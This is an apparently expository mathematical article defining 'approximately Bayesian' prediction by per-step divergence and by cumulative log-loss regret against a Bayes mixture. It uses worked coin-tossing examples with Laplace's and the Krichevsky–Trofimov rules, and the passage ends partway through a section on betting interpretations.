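# What "approximately Bayesian" prediction means: per-step divergence and cumulative log-loss regret

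## What are the two criteria, and what do they compare?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities using evidence. A reasoner starts by assigning a probability to each hypothesis in a set. After every observation, the reasoner raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers the others, by the amounts Bayes' rule specifies. Ohn (2026) points out in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* that exact updating can require too much computation to use while data are still arriving. Most systems that learn from data, including brains and neural networks, show no outward sign of updating this way.

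Researchers still call many of these systems approximately Bayesian. Cognitive scientists have built models of perception, motor control and navigation on the premise that mental processes "conform, or approximately conform, to Bayesian norms" (Rescorla 2024, *Bayesian Models of the Mind*). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian" (2008, *Searching for Bayes-Structure*).

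If an agent does not compute a posterior (the revised probabilities of its hypotheses), we need to say what would make it approximately Bayesian. It must also be possible for an agent to predict well without being approximately Bayesian, or the label adds nothing to saying that the agent predicts well. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, asks what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by executing another, and finds problems with each of three readings. The essay *Against strong bayesianism* reports no principled account of what it would mean to become more Bayesian. Even Yudkowsky grants that someone who knows that a form of cognition is Bayesian, but not how, has little more than a password.

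Two definitions of "approximately Bayesian" prediction are precise enough to use in mathematics. Both compare an agent's predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian, regardless of how the agent produces them. Per-step divergence compares the probabilities the two assign at each step, while cumulative log-loss regret compares the total log loss of those probabilities.

### Predictors and mixtures

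Observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time, each from a finite set of possibilities, and $x_{<t}$ denotes the observations before step $t$. A *predictor* $p$ assigns a probability to each possible next observation after any history, and $p_t$ is its prediction at step $t$. Multiplying the probabilities that $p$ gave to each observation gives a probability $p(x_{1:n})$ for the whole sequence. Conversely, any probability distribution over whole sequences determines a next-step prediction after each history that has positive probability, as Koolen (2026) shows in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*.

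A hypothesis about where the data come from also assigns probabilities to sequences, so hypotheses and predictors are the same kind of object. Take a countable class of hypotheses $\nu$ and give each a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights summing to one. These weights are the *prior*. The *Bayes mixture* is the weighted average

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n}).$$

After a history $x_{<t}$, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of $\nu$ into its *posterior* weight, $w_\nu(x_{<t}) = w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})/\xi(x_{<t})$. The mixture's next prediction, the *posterior predictive*, averages the hypotheses' own predictions with these new weights:

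$$\xi_t(a) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\, \nu(a \mid x_{<t}).$$

The standard small example is a coin of unknown bias. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a toss gives a one, and let the prior be uniform over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, so that an integral replaces the sum. A particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ ones then has mixture probability

$$\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

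Dividing the value for $k+1$ ones in $n+1$ tosses by the value for $k$ ones in $n$ tosses gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$, the probability that the next toss is a one. This is Laplace's rule. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, an example retold in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019). After five thousand years of daily sunrises, the rule gives a probability of about one in 1.8 million that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

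Laplace's rule shows that the opening question is ambiguous. A device that counts ones, adds one, and divides by the number of tosses plus two makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, without storing a distribution over biases. The Bayesian mixture is a function from histories to probabilities, and many different mechanisms can compute or approximate it.

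In some problems the unknown quantity changes over time. A hidden Markov model has an unobserved state that changes at random from step to step and affects the output. The *belief state* is the posterior over that hidden state given the observations so far, and *filtering* is the procedure for updating it. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, which produce a one with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and swaps them with probability 0.1 after each toss. Starting from even odds, observing a one raises the probability of the 0.8 coin to 0.8. The possible swap then lowers it to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the predicted probability of another one is $0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644$. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses separate symbols for the belief before an observation and the belief after it. The distinction matters because only the first is available when the prediction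 is made. If the swap probability were zero, the belief state would be a posterior over a fixed bias.

A predictor can be accurate without carrying a belief state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predict such sources. They stressed that this accuracy did not reveal the mechanism, because a rule of thumb applied to the last few observations could have matched it.

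### Scores and distances

*Log loss* is the score. If a predictor gave probability $q$ to what then happened, its loss on that step is $\log(1/q)$: one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, no loss for certainty that proves right, and infinite loss for an event the predictor had ruled out. (Logarithms here are to base 2, which gives bits; natural logarithms give nats.) Because step probabilities multiply, losses add, and the total over $n$ observations is

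$$L_n(p) = \sum_{t=1}^n -\log p_t(x_t) = -\log p(x_{1:n}).$$

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions before anyone sees the outcome. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ generates the observation:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the order of its arguments matters. *Total variation* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It equals $\tfrac12\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|$, which for a coin is the difference between the two probabilities of a one. The two measures can differ greatly when events are rare. If $P$ gives some outcome a probability of 0.001 and $Q$ gives it zero, moving that 0.001 to another outcome, the total variation is only 0.001 but the KL divergence is infinite.

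From here on, total variation concerns only the next observation. Ryabko defines it over the entire infinite future, which is a much stricter standard. No single predictor can meet that standard for every coin bias, whereas Laplace's rule can meet the standard for the next toss alone.

*Regret* is a difference between two total losses on the same observations, and its meaning depends on whose loss is subtracted. In Koolen's lecture, as in most of learning theory, the comparator is the single hypothesis that turns out, in hindsight, to have had the lowest loss. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) starts from the regret relative to one given hypothesis, then either averages it over the sequences that the hypothesis generates or takes the worst case. The comparator that matters for being approximately Bayesian is the mixture, and the *regret against the mixture*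 is

$$R_n(p) = L_n(p) - L_n(\xi).$$

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, with exact Bayesian predictors. It uses both notions and gives them different names. "Regret" is the expected extra loss over a predictor that knows the true parameters. The "gap to Bayes" is the transformer's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's, which is the expected per-step regret against the mixture. This gap cannot be negative when the test sources come from the prior that the Bayesian predictor uses, but it can be when the experimenters fix the source themselves.

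How far apart can the two comparators lie? The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$L_n(\xi) \le L_n(\mu) + \log\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $\mu$ by at most $\log(1/w_\mu)$, however many observations there are. With two hypotheses of equal weight, the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than that of either hypothesis. The bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it, because the derivation doesn't assume that $\mu$ is true.

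The mixture also never beats the best hypothesis in hindsight, because an average cannot exceed the largest value averaged. For a finite class, the two kinds of regret therefore differ by at most a constant. For an infinite class, the difference can grow without bound. Suppose the hypotheses are all binary sequences that end in an unbroken run of zeros, and each hypothesis predicts its own sequence with certainty. Whatever the first $n$ observations are, some hypothesis predicts them all and has no loss. But an adversary can choose each observation to be one to which the predictor gave probability at most 1/2, so any predictor, including the mixture, can be made to lose at least one bit per step. On such a sequence, the mixture's regret against the best hypothesis grows at least linearly, while its regret against itself is zero.

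The uniform prior over coin biases falls in between. It gives each single bias weight zero, so the bound $\log(1/w_\mu)$ is infinite. Hutter explains that $n$ tosses determine a bias only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bound can instead use the total weight of all the biases in a neighbourhood of that width, and the excess loss grows logarithmically in $n$. For Laplace's rule, Koolen gives the exact worst case, $\log(n+1)$.

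### Five tosses

Suppose the tosses come out one, one, zero, one, one. We compare Laplace's rule with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule, which adds half an imaginary toss of each kind to the counts instead of a whole one. After $k$ ones in $n$ tosses, KT therefore predicts a one with probability $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. Losses and divergences are in bits, and the KL divergence has the mixture's prediction as its first argument.

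| Toss | Outcome | Laplace: chance of a one | KT: chance of a one | Laplace: loss | KT: loss | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | one | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 3 | zero | 3/4 | 5/6 | 2.000 | 2.585 | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| 4 | one | 3/5 | 5/8 | 0.737 | 0.678 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 5 | one | 2/3 | 7/10 | 0.585 | 0.515 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
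| Total | | | | 4.907 | 5.193 | | |

The mixture assigns the whole sequence probability 1/30, for a log loss of 4.907 bits. KT assigns it 7/256, so its regret against the mixture is 0.286 bits. This regret comes from a single toss. After two ones, KT gave a third one a higher probability than the mixture did, so its loss was larger when a zero came up. On every other toss, KT's loss was equal to or lower than the mixture's.

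The best single hypothesis in hindsight is the bias 4/5, with a loss of 3.610 bits. Against it, Laplace's rule has a regret of 1.297 bits and KT has one of 1.583 bits. The difference is again 0.286 bits, because the comparator's loss cancels.

If all five tosses had been ones, KT would have done better than Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule would have lost 2.585 bits, its worst case for five tosses, and KT only 2.023, for a regret against the mixture of −0.562. A predictor can beat the ideal Bayesian on a particular sequence because the mixture minimizes expected loss when the bias is drawn from its prior, not the loss on every sequence. A predictor that gives more weight to lopsided coins, as KT does, will do better on lopsided data.

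### The two criteria

Under the *per-step criterion*, a predictor $p$ is approximately Bayesian if its next-observation predictions $p_t$ stay close to the mixture's predictions $\xi_t$ in KL divergence or total variation.

The *regret criterion* counts $p$ as approximately Bayesian if its regret against the mixture is sublinear, that is, if

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{L_n(p)-L_n(\xi)}{n}\le 0.$$

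In the first criterion, "close" can mean within a fixed tolerance at every step, or increasingly close as data accumulate. It can apply to every history or only on average over the histories that some source produces. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses a strict version, in which the expected KL divergence summed over all steps must stay within a finite budget $\eta$ on sequences generated by the mixture itself. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses the term "Bayes Gap" for a related quantity that applies to predicting the value of an unknown function.

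The second criterion is permissive in a different way, because it only requires cumulative regret to grow more slowly than the number of observations $n$. A regret of $\sqrt{n}$ bits qualifies, which is a thousand bits after a million observations. Sancetta (2012), in *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, applies the same sublinear threshold to the Bayesian's own expected loss relative to the true source, and calls the definition "quite forgiving".

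Checking the per-step criterion requires the mixture's whole distribution at each step, including the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, while regret depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes that did. The per-step criterion also penalizes departures from the mixture whether they raise or lower the log loss, while the regret criterion penalizes only a higher cumulative log loss than the mixture's. A chain-rule identity relates the two criteria when the mixture generates the data, but they can give quite different results on a single sequence.

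KT meets both criteria for every sequence of tosses. Its predictions differ from Laplace's by $|k-\tfrac n2|/((n+1)(n+2))$, which is less than $1/(2n)$, and the KL divergence also goes to zero. Koolen's worst-case bound on KT's regret against the best bias is $\tfrac12\log n + 1$ bits, so after a million tosses its regret against Laplace's mixture is between −20 and +11 bits. KT is also an exact Bayes mixture under the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on biases near 0 and 1, even though it is only approximately Bayesian relative to Laplace's prior. Calling a predictor exactly or approximately Bayesian therefore means little without specifying the class of hypotheses and the prior.

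The two criteria may be too easy to satisfy. In the *realizable case*, the observations come from a hypothesis $\mu$ with positive prior weight. A predictor is *competent* if its expected extra log loss over $\mu$ is sublinear in this case. The mixture is competent by the $\log(1/w_\mu)$ bound, and so are many predictors that nobody designed with a prior in mind. If every competent predictor satisfied a criterion, then "approximately Bayesian", by that criterion, would just mean "predicts well", and Yudkowsky's claim about minds would be true but uninformative. The triviality question is whether either criterion ever excludes a competent predictor.

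## How is cumulative regret related to per-step divergence?

If the mixture itself generates the observations, a predictor's expected regret equals the sum, over all steps, of its expected KL divergence from the mixture. On that reading, the two criteria are the same requirement, but other readings are possible. The per-step criterion leaves open the tolerance, the histories and the distance measure. The regret criterion does not specify whether regret must be small in expectation or on every sequence, whether strongly negative regret disqualifies a predictor, or how slowly regret must grow.

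### The chain rule

Both total losses are sums of losses at single steps, so we can subtract them term by term:

$$R_n(p) = \sum_{t=1}^n \log\frac{\xi_t(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)}.$$

Each term compares the probabilities that the mixture and the predictor assigned to the observed outcome. It is positive when the mixture's probability was higher.

Now let the mixture generate the data. Someone draws a hypothesis with the prior probabilities, then draws the observations from it, and never reveals which hypothesis it was. For an observer who has seen only the history $x_{<t}$, the next observation is $a$ with probability $\xi_t(a)$. The expected value of the $t$-th term, given that history, is therefore

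$$\sum_a \xi_t(a)\log\frac{\xi_t(a)}{p_t(a)} = D(\xi_t\,\|\,p_t).$$

Averaging over histories and adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[R_n(p)] = \sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[D(\xi_t\,\|\,p_t)\big].$$

The left side is also the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences of length $n$, written $D(\xi_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n})$. The *chain rule* for KL divergence is the identity that splits a divergence between sequences into a sum of expected per-step divergences. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* to score language models against Bayesian predictors.

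Three coin tosses are enough to check that expected cumulative regret equals the sum of the expected per-step divergences, with Laplace's rule as the mixture and KT as the predictor. Both rules give even odds on the first toss, so the divergence is 0. On the second toss, Laplace's rule gives a repeat of the first outcome probability 2/3 and KT gives it 3/4, a divergence of 0.0251 bits. Under Laplace's rule, the first two outcomes match with probability 2/3, and the divergence on the third toss is then 0.0322 bits. If they differ, both rules give even odds and the divergence is 0. The expected divergences are therefore 0, 0.0251 and 0.0215 bits, which add up to 0.0466 bits. Computing the expected regret directly from the eight possible sequences gives the same total.

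The total stays below 0.21 bits, however many tosses there are. KT is a mixture of the same coins under the Jeffreys prior, and the divergence between two mixtures of the same hypotheses cannot exceed the divergence between their priors. For the uniform and Jeffreys priors, that divergence is $\log(\pi/e)$, or about 0.209 bits.

Dividing the identity by $n$ shows that expected regret per observation is the average of the expected per-step divergences, so one goes to zero exactly when the other does. Expected regret can't be negative, because no divergence is negative. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* gives a similar identity for squared error, splitting a model's expected error into the Bayesian predictor's own error, which no model can avoid, and the average squared distance between the two predictors.

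Every step counts equally in the sum, so an agent cannot make up for bad early predictions by ending with a good posterior. Ohn makes this point about approximate posteriors, where the errors in each round affect that round's prediction. For the exact mixture, by contrast, a proof can bound the probability of the whole sequence without tracking errors round by round.

### How close, and how often

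The identity also determines how much cumulative regret any per-step tolerance allows. The table gives the total expected regret for four ways the expected divergence might behave.

| Expected KL at step $t$, in bits | Growth of expected regret | Total after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | linear | 10,000 bits |
| $1/\sqrt t$ | like $2\sqrt n$ | 1,999 bits |
| $1/t$ | like $\ln n$ | 14.4 bits |
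| $1/t^2$ | bounded | 1.6 bits |

Keeping per-step divergence within a fixed tolerance does not guarantee sublinear regret. A predictor that diverges from the mixture by 0.01 bits at every step stays within a 0.01-bit tolerance, but its regret grows linearly. Sublinear regret also does not guarantee that every step stays within a fixed tolerance. A predictor that matches the mixture except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it diverges by a full bit, accumulates only 20 bits of expected regret in a million steps, but it never stops making these occasional bad predictions.

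We can judge how strict the regret criterion should be by comparing a predictor's regret against the mixture with the mixture's excess expected loss over the true source. Sancetta notes that this excess grows like $\ln n$ in most regular problems. A predictor with regret of order $\log n$ therefore has an excess loss over the true source that is at most a constant multiple of the mixture's. With regret of order $\sqrt n$, the regret eventually becomes much larger than the mixture's excess loss.

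Bounded expected regret is much stronger than either. If the expected divergences add up to at most $\eta$ bits, then the expected number of steps at which the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $\eta/\varepsilon$. KT's total is 0.21 bits on data from Laplace's mixture, so the expected number of tosses on which it diverges from the mixture by more than 0.01 bits is at most 21, however long the sequence. A finite total also implies that the divergence goes to zero with probability one.

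Mathematicians have named several of these grades. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, study when two forecasters' opinions *merge*, that is, become and stay close as both see more data. Their definitions vary the distance, how far ahead the forecasts look, how close the forecasters must be at the start, and whether the distances merely go to zero or have a finite sum. Ryabko distinguishes convergence at every step, convergence of the running average, and convergence of the expected running average. For the absolute difference between next-step probabilities, each of these implies the next, but none implies the one before. For KL divergence, the second doesn't imply the third. The running average can go to zero with probability one while its expectation does not, because rare histories can have very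 large divergences.

The order of the arguments also matters. The mixture comes first in the identity because it determines how often each outcome occurs. The reverse divergence $D(p_t\,\|\,\xi_t)$ weights outcomes by the predictor's probabilities, so outcomes the predictor wrongly rules out add nothing to it. A small reverse divergence therefore does not bound regret. Suppose the mixture assigns probability 0.999 to a one and the predictor assigns it probability 1. The reverse divergence is 0.0014 bits, but a zero comes up about once in a thousand tosses, and the predictor's loss on the first zero is infinite.

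### From KL divergence to total variation, and back

Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. *Pinsker's inequality* converts a bound on KL divergence into a bound on total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2 \le \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,Q) \quad\text{(in nats)}.$$

When the divergence is measured in bits, the factor on the right is $\tfrac12\ln 2$, about 0.35, so a divergence of 0.01 bits means the total variation is at most 0.059.

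The proof is short. Consider first a coin to which $P$ gives bias $a$ and $Q$ gives bias $b$. The total variation is $|a-b|$. Hold $a$ fixed and look at the difference $D(P\,\|\,Q) - 2(a-b)^2$, which is zero when $b=a$. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is

$$(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right).$$

Since $b(1-b)$ is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore never falls as $b$ moves away from $a$ in either direction, so it is never negative. With more than two outcomes, we can put the outcomes that $P$ gives more probability than $Q$ does into one group and the rest into another. This grouping leaves the total variation unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence, so the result for coins implies the general case.

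Because the square root is concave, the inequality also holds for averages, so the average total variation over $n$ steps is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence in nats. If the mixture generates the data and the predictor's expected regret is $\sqrt n$ bits, then after a million steps the average divergence is 0.001 bits and the expected average total variation is at most 0.019. Sublinear expected regret therefore makes the average total variation go to zero. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) describes such predictions as accurate "except for rare times". The sum of the total variations can still be infinite, even when expected regret stays bounded. For example, if the divergences shrink like $1/t^2$, the total variation can shrink like $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit.

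No general inequality holds in the other direction. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, explain that distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have arbitrarily large KL divergence. The divergence is infinite if the predictor gives zero probability to an outcome that the mixture considers possible, and it can be very large if the predictor gives that outcome a tiny probability. For example, if the mixture gives an outcome probability 0.001 and the predictor gives it $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the divergence is about a thousand bits per step.

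A floor under the predictor's probabilities repairs this. If $Q$ gives every outcome at least probability $q_{\min}$, then Sason and Verdú's bound, restated for total variation as defined here, is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \le \log\left(1+\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2}{q_{\min}}\right).$$

With a total variation of 0.01 and a floor of 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.029 bits. With a floor of one in a million, the bound rises to 7.7 bits. A limit on the ratio $P/Q$ also bounds the divergence. If the predictor gives every outcome at least half the probability that the mixture gives it, the divergence in bits is at most twice the total variation. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) derives the best possible bound from the total variation and the largest and smallest values of the ratio.

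Mixing a small share $\lambda$ of the uniform distribution into any predictor puts a floor under its probabilities. This increases log loss by at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ on each observation, or 0.0145 bits for a share of one percent. Over a million observations, the increase could add up to 14,500 bits, which is linear regret. A share that shrinks like $1/t$ adds only about $\log n$ in total, but it also lowers the floor over time, which weakens the bound on KL.

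This problem arises in practice for predictors that learn from samples. Li and Teng show that a predictor trained on any finite number of sequences can have infinite expected KL divergence from the mixture, because it may give zero probability to something absent from the training data. They instead use the squared difference between probabilities, which stays finite. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) keeps the KL divergence but truncates it at a fixed level.

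So a per-step criterion in total variation is weaker than one in KL divergence, and without a floor it does not bound regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that sublinear total KL divergence implies closeness in total variation at all but rare times, and that the converse is generally false.

### When one hypothesis generates the data

Expectations under the mixture are averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. An agent in the world usually faces a single source. Let that source be a hypothesis $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$, and compare both predictors with it. Adding and subtracting $L_n(\mu)$ inside the regret gives

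$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R_n(p)] = D(\mu_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n}) - D(\mu_{1:n}\,\|\,\xi_{1:n}).$$

The predictor's expected regret is now its divergence from the truth minus the mixture's divergence from the truth. It can therefore be zero even when the predictor and the mixture disagree. Suppose a coin is fair, the mixture assigns heads probability 0.6, and the predictor assigns it 0.4. Each is 0.029 bits from the truth, so the expected regret at that step is zero, although the divergence between them is 0.117 bits and the total variation is 0.2.

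Expected regret can also be negative, but only to a limited extent. The predictor's distance from the truth is at least zero. The mixture's is at most $\log(1/w_\mu)$, by the dominance bound. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R_n(p)] \ge -\log\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

A predictor's expected gain over the mixture is at most the negative log of the prior weight on the truth, and it can gain that much only by knowing the truth in advance. Take two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and equal prior weight, and a predictor that always assumes 0.8. If the bias is 0.8, the predictor's expected regret falls toward −1 bit but never below it. If the bias is 0.2, its expected log loss is 1.2 bits per toss higher than that of the true distribution. Averaged over the two coins, its expected regret is positive and grows linearly with the number of tosses, as the identity requires.

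Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses the limit on the mixture's distance from the truth to show that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for a given outcome is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)/\varepsilon^2$. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is about 690 expected errors of more than 0.1 over an unlimited run. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the bound in expectation to infinitely many possible observations. It also considers whether the total error is small with high probability, which a bound in expectation does not settle.

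In an experiment, Feder and Urbanke tossed coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 and compared two exact Bayesian predictors. One was a mixture whose prior contained only those two biases, and the other was Laplace's rule, which uses a uniform prior. Over 256 predictions, the regret of Laplace's rule against the two-coin mixture was 2.29 bits. This regret is the difference between the two predictors' distances from the truth. By then the mixture is almost one bit from the truth, the most that uncertainty between two coins can add, so Laplace's rule must be about 3.3 bits from the truth.

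KT and Laplace's rule are closer when compared on one coin at a time. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* shows that, for biases away from 0 and 1, any rule that adds a fixed amount to the counts has an expected one-step excess loss of about $1/(2m)$ nats after $m$ tosses, relative to predicting with the true bias. The amount added affects only terms of order $1/m^2$ and smaller, so the leading terms cancel when we subtract one rule's excess from the other's, and the remainders have a finite sum. KT's expected regret against Laplace's rule approaches 0.65 bits for a fair coin and −0.55 bits for a coin of bias 0.95. On a coin that always lands the same way, it falls without limit, reaching about −9 bits after a million tosses. This is consistent with the lower bound because the uniform prior gives any single bias zero weight.

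If we average the regret over hypotheses with the prior weights, the distance between $p$ and $\xi$ comes back:

$$\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[R_n(p)] = D(\xi_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n}).$$

A small average can hide a large loss under an improbable hypothesis. Li and Teng work out how large. If the divergence on the right is at most $\eta$, then the predictor's total divergence from $\mu$ is at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

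They also show that the term $\eta/w_\mu$ is unavoidable, up to a constant factor. A predictor can match the mixture except after a history that is nearly certain under $\mu$ and very unlikely under the mixture, where it gives even odds for a long stretch. Under the mixture, each altered step adds to the expected divergence at most one bit times the tiny probability of reaching that history. Under $\mu$, the predictor almost always reaches it, so nearly all the extra loss from each altered step counts. If $\eta$ is one bit and $w_\mu$ is one in a thousand, the total extra loss can be of the order of a thousand bits.

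For a fixed hypothesis, though, dividing by $w_\mu$ doesn't change the rate of growth. If expected regret is sublinear when the mixture generates the data, the predictor's excess loss is sublinear under every hypothesis with positive weight, which makes it competent. When $\mu$ itself generates the data, the mixture's expected excess loss over $\mu$ is between zero and $\log(1/w_\mu)$. The predictor's expected regret and its expected excess loss over $\mu$ therefore differ by at most a constant, so one is sublinear exactly when the other is. In expectation, and in the realizable case, the regret criterion accepts exactly the competent predictors. The answer to the triviality question is therefore that this version of the criterion adds nothing to competence.

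### Regret on a single sequence

An agent lives through one sequence, on which its regret need not be near the expected value. When the mixture generates the data, we can write the regret as

$$R_n(p) = \sum_{t=1}^n D(\xi_t\,\|\,p_t) + \text{luck},$$

where the divergences are those along the history that actually occurred. The luck term adds up the differences between each step's log ratio and its expected value, so at every step its expected change is zero. Huttegger and colleagues build their main proof on this split: the KL divergence at each step is the predictable part of the growth in the log ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities.

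Luck can easily outweigh divergence on short sequences. In the earlier five-toss example, KT's per-step divergences from Laplace's rule add up to only 0.063 bits, but its regret is 0.286 bits. For five ones in a row, the divergences add up to more, 0.120 bits, yet the regret is negative. Regret on a single sequence is therefore a noisy measure of how close two predictors are, and negative regret does not mean that they agree.

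Large negative regret is unlikely when the mixture generates the data. The expected value of the ratio $p(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})$ is the sum of $p(x_{1:n})$ over the sequences to which the mixture assigns positive probability, which is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio is at least $2^c$ with probability at most $2^{-c}$, so a predictor beats the mixture by ten bits or more with probability at most one in 1,024. If a hypothesis $\mu$ generates the data, the same argument applied to $p/\mu$ shows that the predictor beats the mixture by more than $\log(1/w_\mu)+c$ bits with probability at most $2^{-c}$.

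The one-sided regret criterion allows a predictor to keep beating the mixture. A two-sided version would exclude such predictors, because it would require regret per observation to go to zero. In the realizable case no such predictors exist, except on a set of sequences with total probability zero, so the two versions can disagree only when the data come from outside the class. For example, on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the coin mixture (Laplace's rule) loses about one bit per toss, while a predictor that assigns probability 1 to that sequence loses nothing. After $n$ tosses, that predictor's regret is close to $-n$ bits, so it is approximately Bayesian relative to the coin mixture under the one-sided criterion but not under the two-sided one.

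When the data come from outside the class, small per-step divergence after every history also doesn't guarantee small expected regret. The divergence $D(\xi_t\,\|\,p_t)$ weights each outcome by the mixture's probability for it, and the real source may produce that outcome far more often. If the mixture gives an outcome probability 0.001 and the predictor gives it 0.0001, the divergence is only 0.002 bits, but the outcome adds 3.3 bits of regret each time it occurs. To limit regret whichever outcomes occur, we need an upper limit on the ratio $\xi_t(a)/p_t(a)$ for every outcome $a$.

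The strictest versions of the regret criterion do impose a limit on every sequence. Regret never exceeds $\log(1/c_n)$ exactly when

$$p(x_{1:n}) \ge c_n\,\xi(x_{1:n})$$

for every sequence of length $n$. Ryabko analyses this condition for an arbitrary pair of distributions, one of which generates the data, so his results apply with the mixture in that role. If $c_n$ shrinks more slowly than exponentially, which makes the regret bound sublinear, the expected average divergence goes to zero. If the bound grows no faster than $\sqrt n/\log n$, the average divergence along the actual history also goes to zero with probability one.

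Convergence at every step is harder to guarantee. If $c_n$ is a constant, so that regret is bounded on all sequences, the next-step predictions converge with probability one. But Ryabko proves that for any $c_n$ that goes to zero, however slowly, some pair of distributions satisfies the condition and has next-step predictions that do not converge. A predictor's regret could grow as slowly as $\log\log n$, which is less than five bits after a million observations, and its predictions might still repeatedly depart from the mixture's.

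## Which predictors meet one criterion and fail the other?

Small binary examples are enough to separate the two criteria in both directions. In the first four below, the mixture generates the data, so expected regret is the sum of the expected KL divergences. Three of the four use a mixture whose only hypothesis is a fair coin, which gives a one probability 0.5 at every step. If $p$ gives it probability $0.5+\delta$ instead, the total variation is $|\delta|$ and the KL divergence is

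$$-\tfrac12\log(1-4\delta^2)\approx 2.9\,\delta^2\ \text{bits}.$$

### A constant error

Let $p$ give a one probability 0.55 at every step. The total variation per step is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.00725 bits, so $p$ looks close to the mixture by either measure. After a million tosses, though, its expected regret is 7,250 bits, with a standard deviation of only about 145 bits, so chance has little effect on the total. A per-step criterion with a fixed tolerance therefore doesn't keep cumulative regret small.

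The error can also be measured in money. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, imagine two people who disagree about a coin in this way and construct a bet that both want to take. With an error of 0.05, the person who believes the coin is fair pays 19 dollars when the toss is a one and collects 21 dollars when it is a zero, so each side expects to gain a dollar per toss. If the coin is fair, the believer in $p$ loses about a million dollars over a million tosses. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that a small disagreement that never shrinks amounts to total disagreement about the long run. Under $p$, the frequency of ones tends to 0.55 with probability one, an outcome that has probability zero under the mixture.

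Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, proves a related result without assuming that either forecaster is right. A bettor starts with one dollar against each forecaster and always bets at that forecaster's own odds. At each step the bettor acts as if the true probabilities were the geometric mean of the two forecasts, rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling factor is the *Hellinger integral*,

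$$H_t=\sum_a\sqrt{\xi_t(a)\,p_t(a)},$$

which is 1 when the forecasts agree and smaller when they differ. Whatever the coin does, the geometric mean of the two capitals grows by a factor of $1/H_t$. Here $H_t$ is 0.99875, so after about 3,670 tosses the geometric mean reaches 100. At least one of the two capitals must then be 100 or more, which on the scale that Vovk borrows from the statistician Harold Jeffreys is the threshold for decisive evidence against a forecaster.

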